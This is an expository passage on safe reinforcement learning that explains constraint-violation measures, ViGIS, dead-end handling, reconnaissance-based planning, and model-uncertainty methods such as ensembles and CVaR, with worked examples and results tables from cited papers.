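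$$V_C(s,a) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(c_i,\,p_i)\in C}\max\bigl\{0,\ \hat P(c_i \mid s,a) - p_i\bigr\},$$

where P̂(cᵢ | s,a) is the estimated probability that the action violates constraint cᵢ.

Suppose an automatic taxi is allowed at most a 0.1 chance of entering a high-crime area and a 0.5 chance of entering a storm. For one turn, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4. The first exceeds its limit by 0.2. The second is 0.1 below its limit, but this counts as 0 and does not offset the first. The violation measure is the average, (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1.

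Because the measure is an average, adding constraints unrelated to an action lowers the action's score. With two more constraints that this turn cannot violate, the same turn scores 0.05. A designer who adds such constraints therefore has to lower any threshold above 0, or the rule becomes more lenient. Only a threshold of 0 avoids this, because the average is 0 only if every constraint is within its tolerance.

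Nana used the measure in two ways. One was to put it inside the reward, so that dangerous actions earn less. The other was to keep it separate, in a version of the weighted criterion of Geibel and Wysotzki. In the second use, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) - w\,U(s,a),$$

where Q is the usual estimate of return and U is a running estimate of present and future violation. After each step to a next state s′, the agent updates U with

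$$U(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,U(s,a) + \alpha\bigl(V_C(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a'} U(s',a')\bigr),$$

where α is the learning rate.

Because this update takes a minimum, U assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible from the next step onwards, whereas standard Q-learning assumes that it takes the most rewarding action at every later step. The difference Q − wU can therefore combine the return of a high-risk policy with the risk of a safer one, although no single policy achieves both. Geibel and Wysotzki avoid this mismatch by measuring risk under the policy that the agent actually follows. Including the risk measure in the reward also avoids it, because the agent then learns one value for one policy. With separate tables, however, the designer can change w without retraining, provided the agent learned Q and U independently of w.

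Both uses change how the policies rank but exclude none of them, as with any fixed penalty.

### ViGIS with known transitions

Westley and Rens use the measure to exclude actions outright. Their method, Violation-Guided Identification of Safety (ViGIS), first finds the safe actions without considering reward, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning using only those actions.

In the variant called ViGIS-P, the algorithm computes the marks in advance from known transition probabilities. The designer supplies a function δ(c, s′) that equals 1 if state s′ violates constraint c and 0 otherwise. For every state and action, the algorithm then takes three steps:

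1. It adds up the probabilities of all the next states that violate each constraint:

$$\hat P(c \mid s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\delta(c,s').$$

2. It computes the violation measure from these sums and the tolerances.
3. It marks the action as safe if the measure is at most β, the violation threshold.

In the second phase, a Q-learning agent picks a random safe action when exploring and otherwise picks the safe action with the highest estimated return. The restriction affects only the choice of action, so it also works with other algorithms. Like the safe set of a CMDP, the marks do not depend on the reward, so the designer can reuse them for a new task with the same dangers.

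The running time is proportional to |S|² × |A| × |C|, because the algorithm checks every possible next state for every state, action and constraint. For a 20-by-20 maze with four actions and two constraints, that is 400² × 4 × 2 = 1,280,000 calculations. If each move can end in only three squares, storing only those three reduces the total to 9,600. A large number of states is harder to work around. Dividing each of cart-pole's four state variables into 100 intervals gives 100 million states, and the full calculation for two actions and one constraint would take 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations.

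### Learning which actions are unsafe

The other variant, ViGIS-L, does not need the transition probabilities. The agent first practises in a simulator, where violations do no harm. It starts each trial in a random state and takes a fixed number of actions, without pursuing the goal. After each step, it scores the state it has reached,

$$W(s') = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(c_i,\,p_i)\in C}\max\bigl\{0,\ \delta(c_i,s') - p_i\bigr\},$$

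and updates a table in the same way as Nana's U, with W(s′) in place of V_C(s,a).

Westley and Rens justify the replacement by noting that, with unlimited exploration, the agent makes each transition with its true relative frequency. This argument works only when the tolerances are 0. In the taxi example, the average of W over many repetitions of the turn is (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5)/2 = 0.235, while the violation measure is 0.1. The storm should contribute nothing, because its probability is within the tolerance, but it contributes almost half of the learned score because W subtracts the tolerance from each outcome, which is either 0 or 1, rather than from the probability. All the tolerances in the taxi and bank robber experiments were 0, so the two formulas agreed and the experiments could not test the separate tolerances, which Westley and Rens present as one of the method's main novelties.

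The learned table also covers violations beyond the next step, so an action scores above 0 if it leads to one later, even when the agent does its best to avoid it. The scores are discounted sums and can exceed 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, violating every constraint at every step gives a score of 10. Westley and Rens therefore rescaled the learned values in the two grid tasks, but left an analytical method for doing so to future work.

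If the table starts at 0, an action the agent has never tried in the simulator also counts as safe. Random starting states reduce this danger in a small grid, but they cannot cover a large state space evenly.

### Results in a grid, a game and cart-pole

The taxi drives through a ten-by-ten grid that contains cliffs, high-crime areas, potholes and storms. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The taxi receives a large reward at its destination, a penalty for each violation and −1 for any other move. An episode ends when the taxi reaches its destination or drives over a cliff. The baselines were ordinary Q-learning and pessimistic Q-learning, which Gaskett proposed in 2003. The pessimistic agent values the next state by a weighted average of the values of its best and worst actions, with equal weights in this experiment. Westley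 and Rens ran every experiment 30 times.

With all four constraints and β = 0, ViGIS-P averaged 0.71 violations per trial and ViGIS-L averaged 0.20, compared with about 1.51 for pessimistic Q-learning. These averages cover only the task-learning phase, so they exclude ViGIS-L's violations in its simulator. Excluding them is fair if using the simulator has no downside, but the two baselines had no such practice.

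Ordinary Q-learning earned far more reward than ViGIS or pessimistic Q-learning, even after the penalties for its violations were deducted. A long detour at one point per move can lose more points than an occasional penalty, and a strict threshold can make such detours extreme. Suppose the taxi is on a one-lane road with a cliff on one side and a wall on the other. Driving straight ahead has a 10% chance of sending the taxi over the cliff at each move, so β = 0 forbids it. The only safe move is to steer into the wall, which makes the taxi slip one square forwards or backwards, with a 10% chance of each. If the road is closed behind it, the taxi needs 150 moves on average to advance five squares, compared with about six for a taxi that drives straight ahead and survives.

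Larger thresholds generally led to more violations, partly because the measure averages over the constraints. If the taxi steers straight at a cliff and no other danger is nearby, it has a 0.8 chance of violating one of four constraints. The measure is 0.8/4 = 0.2, so a threshold of 0.2 allows ViGIS-P to make this move. At β = 0.5, even an action that is certain to violate two of the four constraints passes, so neither this threshold nor β = 0.8 excludes much. Westley and Rens could not explain why agents with β = 0.5 committed more violations early in training than those with β = 0.8.

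In the bank robber game, the agent has to take money from a vault and return to the entrance without being caught by a guard, who moves to a random adjacent square after each of the agent's moves. Neither variant had any violations, and their reward curves were almost identical, with a high average reward by the end of training. Westley and Rens see this as a sign of the method's potential where the agent fully controls its own movements. Although the guard moves randomly, the agent can avoid every violation because it always has a move that takes it out of the guard's reach.

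In the cart-pole task, the cart has to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Westley and Rens tested only ViGIS-L on this task, using one neural network for violations and another for the task. They compared it with an ordinary deep Q-network, the neural-network form of Q-learning. ViGIS-L averaged 5.65 violations per trial, 29% fewer than the ordinary network's 7.92. Rewards were similar, although the ordinary network earned more after about 350 trials.

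The smaller improvement may have to do with the threshold, which was again 0. A table can hold an exact 0 for a safe action, but a neural network's output is almost never exactly 0, so small errors determine whether a harmless action passes. A slightly positive threshold would be less sensitive to these errors, but the designer would have to find a suitable value for a score with no fixed scale.

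### Dead ends

ViGIS-P looks only one step ahead, so it can lead the agent into a dead end, a state in which every available action counts as unsafe. Westley and Rens give the example of a robot with no charging station nearby and only enough battery power for one more action, so any action will empty the battery. One step earlier, with power for two actions, no single action empties the battery, so one-step marking allows them all.

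In the taxi world, the dead ends are two squares at the corner where a cliff and a high-crime area meet. Entering either square violates no constraint, so the algorithm lets the taxi enter. From there, even the safest moves have a 10% chance of a violation. Westley and Rens found that all the violations of ViGIS-P with β = 0 occurred on these two squares. The number of violations rose sharply when they added crime as a second constraint, but only slightly with the third and fourth, which created no new dead ends. ViGIS-L had fewer violations for every number of constraints, probably because its table takes later violations into account, so the taxi can turn away before it reaches the corner.

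An agent in a dead end needs a fallback rule. Westley and Rens compared three:

- Taking the action with the highest expected reward. They used this rule in their main taxi comparisons, so the averages of 0.71 and 0.20 reflect it.
- Taking the action with the lowest expected violation, which led to fewer violations for both variants.
- Taking no action, which led to none.

The third rule works only where stopping is possible and harmless. For a car in fast traffic, or the cart with its falling pole, doing nothing is dangerous. The rule also needs outside help, either a program to restart the trial or a person to move the robot. A taxi that stops at the edge of a cliff is safe, but it does not deliver its passenger.

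A better repair is to remove dead ends before the agent can enter them. The algorithm treats every dead end as an unsafe state and deletes all actions that might lead to it. This may leave other states with no safe action, so the algorithm repeats the step until nothing changes. Every round except the last turns at least one more state into a dead end, so the algorithm takes at most |S| + 1 rounds. For the robot, the first rounds rule out being two steps from a charger with power for one, then three steps away with power for two, and so on. The robot therefore turns back while it can still reach the charger. With β = 0, tolerances of 0 and correct transition probabilities, the agent can then stay safe forever from any state not treated as unsafe. If the starting state is treated as unsafe, no policy is free of risk, and the designer finds this out before training begins.

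In a random environment, repeated deletion can remove far too much. Suppose an agent can wait in a yard or enter a lane. In the lane, it can go forwards into a corner or turn back, but if it turns back, it has a 10% chance of slipping into the corner. Every action in the corner has a 10% chance of causing an accident and otherwise returns the agent to the lane.

| Round | New dead end | Actions deleted as a result |
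|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corner | Going forwards and turning back in the lane |
| 2 | Lane | Entering the lane from the yard |
| 3 | None | None |

The agent has to stay in the yard, even though its chance of an accident before returning would be only about 1.1% if it entered the lane and turned back whenever it could. Repeated deletion treats a small chance of reaching a state with a small chance of an accident like a certain accident.

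*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) presents SUCBVI, an algorithm that learns to avoid such states while it learns the task. It keeps a set of unsafe states for each step of the episode and records which next states each action may lead to. Xiong and colleagues do not assume that a safe action always exists. They prove that total violations grow no faster than the square root of the length of training.

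Part of the proof bounds the number of episodes in which an action leads to a state that the algorithm did not predict. The algorithm then loses control of the rest of the episode, and violations can occur at up to H steps, where H is the episode's length. Each such episode reveals a new transition, so there can be at most S²AH of them, with S states and A actions. For the taxi grid with episodes of 50 steps, this bound is 2 million episodes. If each move can end in only three squares, it falls to 60,000, which is still many for a physical vehicle.

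Other methods train the fallback instead of fixing it in advance. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses one policy for the task and another for recovery. When the estimated long-run probability of a violation exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy takes over and tries to bring it back down. The method learns this probability partly from earlier examples of violations, which need not show anyone completing the task. RESPO, one of Lin and colleagues' comparison methods, similarly divides its behaviour by state. Ganai, Gong and colleagues explain in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the agent maximises reward in states from which it can avoid all violations, and elsewhere acts as safely as possible to get back to them.

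### A threat function for long-run danger

An earlier two-phase method measures long-run danger from the start. Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues (2019), in *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP*, split a constrained problem into a reconnaissance phase, which works out how dangerous each action is, and a planning phase, which maximises reward using only the acceptable actions. The danger of an action depends on what the agent does next, so the designer first chooses a baseline policy π₀. The threat of taking action a in state s at time t is the expected total danger if the agent follows the baseline afterwards:

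$$\mathcal{T}_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} b^k d_k \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right],$$

where d_k is the danger at step k, T is the length of the episode and b is a discount factor. An action is secure if its threat is at most a threshold x at every time step.

In the yard example, suppose the baseline always turns back in the lane and waits in the yard. Without discounting, the threat of entering the lane is then about 0.011, so the agent may enter under a threshold of 0.02 but not under one of 0.005. Repeated deletion forbids entry regardless of the threshold.

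The agent will not actually follow the baseline, because it wants to earn more reward. Maeda and colleagues therefore set the threshold well below the limit c on the total danger. Each time the agent replaces the baseline's choice with another secure action, it adds at most x to the expected danger, since x is the highest threat that a secure action may have. It can do this at every step, so they require

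$$x = \frac{c}{1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} b^t}.$$

If the limit is a 5% chance of a crash in an episode of 200 steps, and b is 1, the threshold is 0.05/200 = 0.00025. A baseline that meets the threshold from the start must be 200 times safer than the final policy has to be. The threshold can be higher if the agent rarely departs from the baseline. It would be about 0.0046 if the agent had a 5% chance of departing from it at each step.

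When no action is secure, the agent takes the one with the lowest threat. The second fallback rule for ViGIS uses the same idea, but here it is part of the safety proof. The lowest-threat action is at least as safe as the baseline's choice, so it does not increase the bound. The guarantee still requires the baseline to meet the threshold at the start of the episode.

Maeda and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In Circuit, a car has to complete a lap without hitting the walls. In Jam, the agent has to leave a room without bumping into eight randomly moving objects. In Point Gather, it has to collect apples and avoid bombs. For the first two tasks, their baseline policy ignored all obstacles, kept its direction 60% of the time and otherwise turned at random. They did not require this policy to be safe, so the guarantee does not cover the experiments. But if even a policy that ignores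 obstacles would probably not crash after an action, that action is likely to be cautious.

Because the baseline ignores obstacles, Maeda and colleagues could estimate the threat from one obstacle at a time. They treated a wall as a row of fixed points and added the separate estimates, since the probability of hitting at least one obstacle is never more than the sum of the probabilities for each. This kept the calculation manageable and let them reuse the result with other walls and numbers of obstacles. They trained a neural network on simulated paths, 10,000 from each of 100,000 starting states. In a later version of the work, *Reconnaissance for Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2021), Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues note that safety is particularly hard to ensure in rare, dangerous situations, but a simulator can start in those situations directly. Each path lasted only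 five steps, so the network could not learn about dangers that take longer to develop.

The table gives the reward in each setting, with the crash probability in brackets. The look-ahead planner simulates four steps ahead in Circuit and three in Jam before each action. The deep Q-network uses the smallest penalty weight that Maeda and colleagues tried in each task (w = 0 in Circuit and w = 5 in Jam). Its reward already includes a fixed deduction for each collision.

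| Setting | Reconnaissance and planning | Look-ahead planner | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit, training track | 1,439 (0) | 1,055 (0.35) | 1,432 (0.05) |
| Circuit, narrower track | 377 (0) | 959 (0.55) | −151 (1.0) |
| Circuit, circular track | 130 (0) | 351 (0) | −189 (1.0) |
| Jam, 3 obstacles | 78.2 (0) | 77.5 (0.05) | 77.2 (0.04) |
| Jam, 8 obstacles (training) | 69.1 (0) | 65.3 (0.20) | 47.1 (0.38) |
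| Jam, 15 obstacles | 33.0 (0.02) | 36.6 (0.45) | 16.5 (0.66) |

On the training track and with eight obstacles, the reconnaissance method had the highest reward and no crashes. It was also much faster than the planner, taking 1.2 seconds per episode in Jam while the planner took 285. Increasing the network's penalty did not make it perform as well as the reconnaissance method. At w = 200, the network crashed in 40% of episodes on the training track, more often than without the extra penalty.

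The method's safety also transferred well, but its reward was low. It earned 377 points on the narrower track, about 30% of the 1,250 points for one lap of the original track. On the circular track, the planner also avoided all crashes and earned almost three times as much. The agent had probably become too cautious there, since a threat based on a careless driver rises quickly near walls. In Point Gather, a penalised network earned more reward than the reconnaissance method but crashed in about 80% of episodes.

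Maeda and colleagues also made dead ends less likely in Jam. They found that an agent sometimes could not avoid a collision whatever it did, so they added safe zones in three corners of the room. Obstacles disappeared when they entered these zones.

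## When the learned model is wrong

Maeda and colleagues estimated danger with a simulator of the task itself. An agent that learns its own model has to use that model's predictions to check whether a policy stays within budget, so errors in the model may lead it to accept a policy that exceeds the budget in reality.

### How optimisation exploits model error

A policy whose true cost exceeds the budget can pass the check only if the model underestimates that cost. Dangerous shortcuts often yield high reward, so a search for high return tends to find these policies.

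As with CPO, a route that fails 7% of the time has about a 29% chance of passing a 5% limit in 100 test episodes. If the agent tests ten such routes separately, the chance that at least one passes is about 97%. If these routes earn more than the safe ones, the agent will almost certainly choose a route that breaks the limit, even though none of the ten estimates is biased. Testing more such routes raises the chance further.

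*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines two transition models as exploitable if some policy π has a higher value than another policy π′ under one model and a lower value under the other. If policies may change over time, this happens for every pair of models except those that rank all policies identically or give all of them the same value. The paper also proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies that don't change over time. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not guarantee safety. For a relaxed definition of exploitation, the paper derives a planning horizon within which it cannot occur.

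These results concern how policies rank, but whether a policy meets a budget depends on the size of its cost. A model that halves every failure probability still ranks the three routes correctly by both return and cost. But it gives the short route a failure probability of 0.05 instead of the true 0.1, so the route wrongly passes a budget of 0.05.

Exploitation is not always severe in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual returns on a task where a two-link pendulum must swing upright, and finds only small differences over three training runs. It says this is likely due to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. The comparison covers only one task and does not include costs.

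The kind of error can also affect whether a planner is too cautious or unsafe. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) describes a planner that must reach a goal without entering a forbidden disk or leaving a square workspace. When the planner had noisy estimates of its distance from danger, or estimates learned in only half of the workspace, it stopped short of the goal because the estimates indicated dangers that did not exist. When it had exact distances but its speed estimate was off by 80%, it planned a safe path and then broke the constraints in three of five runs.

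Some errors in the cost model are more harmful. If only 2% of recorded steps are unsafe, a classifier that labels every state safe is 98% accurate but misses every unsafe one. Model-free methods can also underestimate cost, and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) counters this by adding an intrinsic cost to the observed one.

### Chance and ignorance

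The agent can be uncertain about an outcome for two reasons. The first is chance, or aleatoric uncertainty. The short route fails one time in ten even if the agent knows this probability exactly, and more data will not reduce this uncertainty. The second is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with experience. An agent that has tried the route only five times is also uncertain about the probability itself.

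A single neural network tends to be overconfident on inputs unlike its training data, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). Researchers therefore often train an ensemble of networks from different starting weights or on different samples of the data. The networks learn similar predictions where data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of the uncertainty due to limited data.

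However, the networks can agree and still be wrong. If the data contain no example of a rare accident, all the networks may predict that the policy is safe.

### Five models of the three routes

Suppose an agent in the three-route task has five models. All of them correctly predict that the long route never fails, but their predictions for the other two routes differ.

| Route | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | True value |
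|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.046 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.042 | 0.04 |

With a budget of 0.05, an agent that relies on the mean takes the short route and fails at twice the permitted rate. An agent that relies on the worst model rejects the short route, because its failure probability under that model is 0.12. But it also rejects the middle route, whose true failure probability is within budget, because the probability under model 5 is 0.07. If the agent has to choose a single route, it takes the long one, and its mean return is 6.0 instead of 7.68.

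This loss can be permanent, because an agent that always takes the long route collects no data about the middle one, so its models of that route never improve. Randomising helps with both problems. The agent can take the short route 5/12 of the time and the long route otherwise, which gives a failure rate of exactly 5% under model 5. Its true failure rate is 4.2%, its mean return is 7.25, and each trip on the short route improves the models.

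A penalty on the total variance of outcomes would barely reflect the disagreement between the five models, even though that disagreement determines whether the short route is admissible. For a single trip on that route, the models together imply a variance of 0.0439 in whether the trip fails. Disagreement between the models accounts for only 0.0015 of this, or about 3.5%, and the rest is chance.

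The agent could also add a safety margin to the mean, such as κ times the standard deviation across the models (κ no longer stands for a limit on CVaR). The standard deviations are 0.039 for the short route and 0.017 for the middle one, so any κ between about 0.10 and 0.46 rejects the short route and admits the middle one. But the designer cannot work out this range without knowing the true failure rates.

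### Planning for the worst model

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applies the worst-case rule to planning. The agent has to learn both the dynamics and which states are unsafe. It models the dynamics with four or five neural networks, each trained on 80% of the data, and identifies unsafe states with a separate classifier based on decision trees. Because unsafe examples are rare, the algorithm stores them separately and limits the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in training.

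At every step, the agent plans as follows:

1. It draws 500 random sequences of eight actions.
2. It simulates each sequence in every network, averages the predicted rewards, and takes the worst predicted cost at each step.
3. It discards the sequences that break the constraint and keeps the 12 with the highest reward among the rest. If every sequence breaks the constraint, it keeps the 12 with the lowest cost.
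4. It draws new sequences from a distribution fitted to those it kept, and repeats the process up to eight times.
5. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

Taking the worst case at each step can be more pessimistic than any single model. If two networks each predict one unsafe step, but at different times, the planner counts two unsafe steps. The planner also discounts cost by a factor of 0.4 per step, so an accident on the fourth step counts only 6% as much as one on the first. If every action sequence is predicted to be unsafe, the planner may therefore choose one that postpones the accident, even if the accident becomes harder to avoid later.

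Liu and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym's goal tasks. They compared it with ordinary cross-entropy planning and with random search, both of which used the same learned models but subtracted a large penalty for violations. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Robust cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with penalty | Random search with penalty |
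|---|---|---|---|
| Point, easier | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point, harder | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, easier | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, harder | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The benchmark usually allows 25 violations per episode, which would be 250 over 10,000 steps. The robust method stayed below 250 in all four tasks, while the other two methods did so only in the easier tasks. Liu and colleagues report that the robust method earned slightly less reward than the others. Their results are not directly comparable with standard Safety Gym scores because they replaced the robot's simulated distance sensors with the relative coordinates of objects, which makes the dynamics easier to learn.

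The experiment does not show how much the worst-case rule contributed. The robust method also discards unsafe sequences before selecting the best, and Liu and colleagues attribute its advantage mainly to this step. If unsafe sequences are given a penalty instead, the 12 best can still include some of them when the robot is close to danger, which shifts the next round of samples towards it. A comparison with a planner that discarded unsafe sequences but averaged cost over the models would have separated the two effects.

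The method also needed far less data than model-free learning. Liu and colleagues report a 40-fold saving on the easier Point task, but their figures, 4 million steps for model-free learning and 10,000 for their method, imply a 400-fold saving.

### A margin adjusted to observed costs

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out how large a safety margin has to be. They bound the true cost of a policy by its predicted cost plus a surcharge for model error:

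$$J_C(\pi) \le \sum_{s,a}\hat x(s,a)\bigl[c(s,a) + \gamma\,V_{\max}\,u(s,a)\bigr].$$

Here x̂ is the policy's occupancy measure in the learned model, V_max is the largest possible future cost from any state, and u(s,a) is an upper bound on the error in the predicted next-state probabilities. The term added for model error is largest for policies that often visit states where u(s,a) is large. If the right-hand side is at most d, the policy meets the cost limit in the real environment.

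For small tasks, they derive u from the number n(s,a) of times the agent has tried an action. With this u, every policy during training stays within budget with high probability, but the margin is very large. For a grid with 64 squares, four actions and a 5% chance that the guarantee for a single model fails, u is about √(79/n). After 100 tries of an action, u is still 0.89, although the error it bounds can never exceed 1. Reducing u to 0.1 takes about 7,900 tries of every action in every square.

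Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such a margin may leave no admissible policy. In practice they use κ/√n(s,a) and adjust κ after each episode:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \kappa + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr).$$

The margin grows when the observed cost is above the budget and shrinks when it is below. This rule has the same form as the standard Lagrange multiplier update and can cause the same cycle. Suppose the five models stay fixed, the step size η is 1, and the margin is κ standard deviations. While the agent takes the middle route, κ falls by 0.01 per round until the short route passes the check. One round on the short route raises κ by 0.05, and the agent returns to the middle route for five rounds. In a real run, the failures on the short route would also correct the models, so the cycle should eventually end.

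In an eight-by-eight grid with random rewards and costs, the adaptive method had no violations in any of 100 simulations and came very close to the best safe policy. Without a margin, the agent also converged to the best safe policy but had the most violations while learning. Fixed values of κ gave lower returns and still allowed some violations, because the same value made the agent too cautious in some grids and not cautious enough in others. Ma and colleagues see the absence of violations as support for their theorem, although the theorem does not cover the adaptive margin they tested.

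Further tests used HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot with a speed limit, and Car-Racing, in which a car seen from above should never skid. In both tasks, the margin came from an ensemble. The table compares the method with two model-free algorithms, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and the first-order method of Zhang and colleagues. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. Return and cost are averaged over the last ten episodes.

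| Task and cost limit | Method | Return | Cost | Training episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 152 | Adaptive margin | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 of 100 |
| HalfCheetah, 152 | PPO with multiplier | 1,437 | 150.7 | 108 of 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah, 152 | First-order method | 1,591 | 160.2 | 203 of 1,000 |
| Car-Racing, 0 | Adaptive margin | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 of 200 |
| Car-Racing, 0 | PPO with multiplier | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 of 1,000 |
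| Car-Racing, 0 | First-order method | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 of 1,000 |

On HalfCheetah, the adaptive method broke the limit in under 2% of its training episodes, compared with 11% and 20% for the others. On Car-Racing, it still broke the limit in 47% of episodes. PPO met the Car-Racing limit of zero, but its return was lower than random actions achieved, so it had probably learned to do very little.

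With κ fixed at 0 or 0.1, costs and violations during training were high in both tasks. With κ fixed at 10, the agent hardly learned the task. Ma and colleagues identify the version with κ = 0 as the constrained cross-entropy method of Liu and colleagues, so they also present these results as a test of that method. They do not mention the worst-case rule in Liu and colleagues' method, and the test may have left it out.

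### Shorter simulations where the models disagree

An agent can also limit how far it trusts its model. SMBPO, the method of Thomas and colleagues, always simulates ten steps ahead. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) instead add up the disagreement between the networks along each simulated path and end the path when the total reaches a limit, so paths are shorter where the networks disagree more. When average disagreement is high, their algorithm also trains the policy on a larger share of real data.

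The methods were compared by the total cost each incurred before it found a policy that met the constraint and reached a set return. For a four-legged robot running between walls, the model-based method's total was 18,000, while the totals for three model-free methods ranged from 385,000 to 527,000. For a two-legged robot behind a moving obstacle, it was 58,000 against at least 100,000, and for a four-legged robot on a circular track, it was 107,000 against at least 1.5 million.

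The saving comes from taking 10 to 20 times fewer real steps. During training, the method stayed within the limit slightly less consistently than the model-free methods. Zanger and colleagues also gave the agent the exact cost function, so it had to learn only the dynamics and the reward. The method performed poorly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, which they attribute partly to the robot's incomplete view of its surroundings.

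### Avoiding unfamiliar states

Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, use no cost signal at all. They treat unfamiliar states as potentially dangerous and subtract a penalty for disagreement from the predicted reward of each plan:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t - w\,\omega.$$

The planner computes ω by simulating each plan 12 times, using one randomly chosen network throughout each simulation. At each step, it measures the spread of the predicted states and divides it by the average spread at that step in earlier simulations. Without this division, later steps would dominate because predictions spread further with time. ω also includes some randomness because each network predicts a random next state. The planner uses four networks, looks ten steps ahead and compares 200 plans in each of five rounds.

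In the main experiment, Radic Webster and Flach trained the networks on cart-pole data from random actions, after deleting all records in which the pole leaned more than 6° to one side. They then held the models fixed and counted the steps the agent spent in the deleted region. Penalizing disagreement between the networks reduced these steps and made results more consistent across three runs, but it also lowered the reward. They ran a similar test with a pendulum. The results appear only as graphs, so the exact drop in reward is unclear.

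The deleted region was unfamiliar, but it was no more dangerous than the corresponding lean to the other side. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can avoid gaps in its data, but it does not test whether the agent avoids accidents. Unfamiliarity can be a poor measure of danger. If an agent has taken the short route 1,000 times, its models have enough data to agree on the failure rate, so the penalty is small even if that rate is high. The same agent would avoid a safe route it had never tried. A penalty on disagreement can therefore support a cost limit, but it cannot replace one where the dangers are familiar.

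### Risk aversion over models

An agent can choose a criterion between the mean and the worst case by applying CVaR to its models, which averages the predictions of the worst fraction α of them. With five models, α = 1 gives the mean and α = 0.2 gives the worst model's prediction. With α = 0.8, the agent averages the predictions of the four worst models, which gives 0.055 for the short route and 0.0475 for the middle one. It then correctly rejects the short route and admits the middle one, as it would at any α between 0.7 and 0.9.

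A worst-case problem gives the same numbers. Suppose an adversary chooses how much weight each of the five models gets, but can give no model more than 1/(5α). At α = 0.8, the limit is 0.25, so the adversary puts 0.25 on each of the four worst models and nothing on the best. The short route's average is again 0.055. Risk aversion across models therefore also protects the agent against a range of errors in the weights it gives them.

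*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) proves this equivalence for a wide class of risk measures that includes CVaR. The theorem covers complete CMDPs, with the risk measure applied to both reward and cost at every transition. Each risk measure corresponds to a set of permitted weights, which may vary by state and action. The agent can therefore obtain the robust solution without searching for the worst distribution during training.

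Their experiments assume that conditions may change after training, a different kind of model uncertainty that more training data cannot remove. Their model-free agent observes a real transition, creates five variants by stretching or shrinking each component of the change by up to 20%, and gives more weight to the worse outcomes. The worst gets about 46% of the weight. Applying these weights to the five-model example gives 0.074 for the short route and 0.054 for the middle one, so both would be narrowly rejected.

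Queeney and Benosman trained agents on five simulated control tasks and tested them after changing the environment. The table shows the share of policies that met the cost limit across all tasks and test conditions. It also shows reward and cost relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

| Method | Within limit | Relative reward | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
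| Average over the variants | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Risk-averse over the variants | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Training with an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

The variants alone raise the share within the limit by 23 percentage points, and risk aversion adds another 6. Training against an adversary that sometimes takes over the controls produced policies that were about as safe, but it requires dangerous actions during training. Queeney and Benosman leave extending the method to errors in a learned model for future work.

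### Staying within budget while learning

A Bayesian agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models and updates it with experience. *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming* (2017) combined this approach with a CMDP to restrict risky exploration. For large tasks, researchers usually approximate the distribution with an ensemble of models.

As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, require the policy to meet the budget in every model of an ensemble, which the agent learns from camera images. Their method, CERL, also changes how the optimiser approaches the limit. In terms of a budget d, it maximises

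$$J_R(\pi) + \mu \log\bigl(d - J_C^{\max}(\pi)\bigr),$$

where J_C^max is the expected cost in the worst model and μ is a small positive weight. The logarithm falls without limit as the cost approaches the budget. Its slope acts as a price on cost, equal to μ divided by the unused budget. With μ = 1, an extra unit of cost is worth 0.1 reward points when 10 units are unused and 2 points when only half a unit is. A Lagrange multiplier rises only after a violation, whereas this price rises before one.

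As and colleagues compared CERL with CPO and with LAMBDA, an earlier method of theirs, on three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles. CERL was the only one to stay within the budget of 25 throughout training. The other two took about 1.5 million steps to meet the budget. CERL's final return was similar to LAMBDA's, although slightly lower in the goal task.

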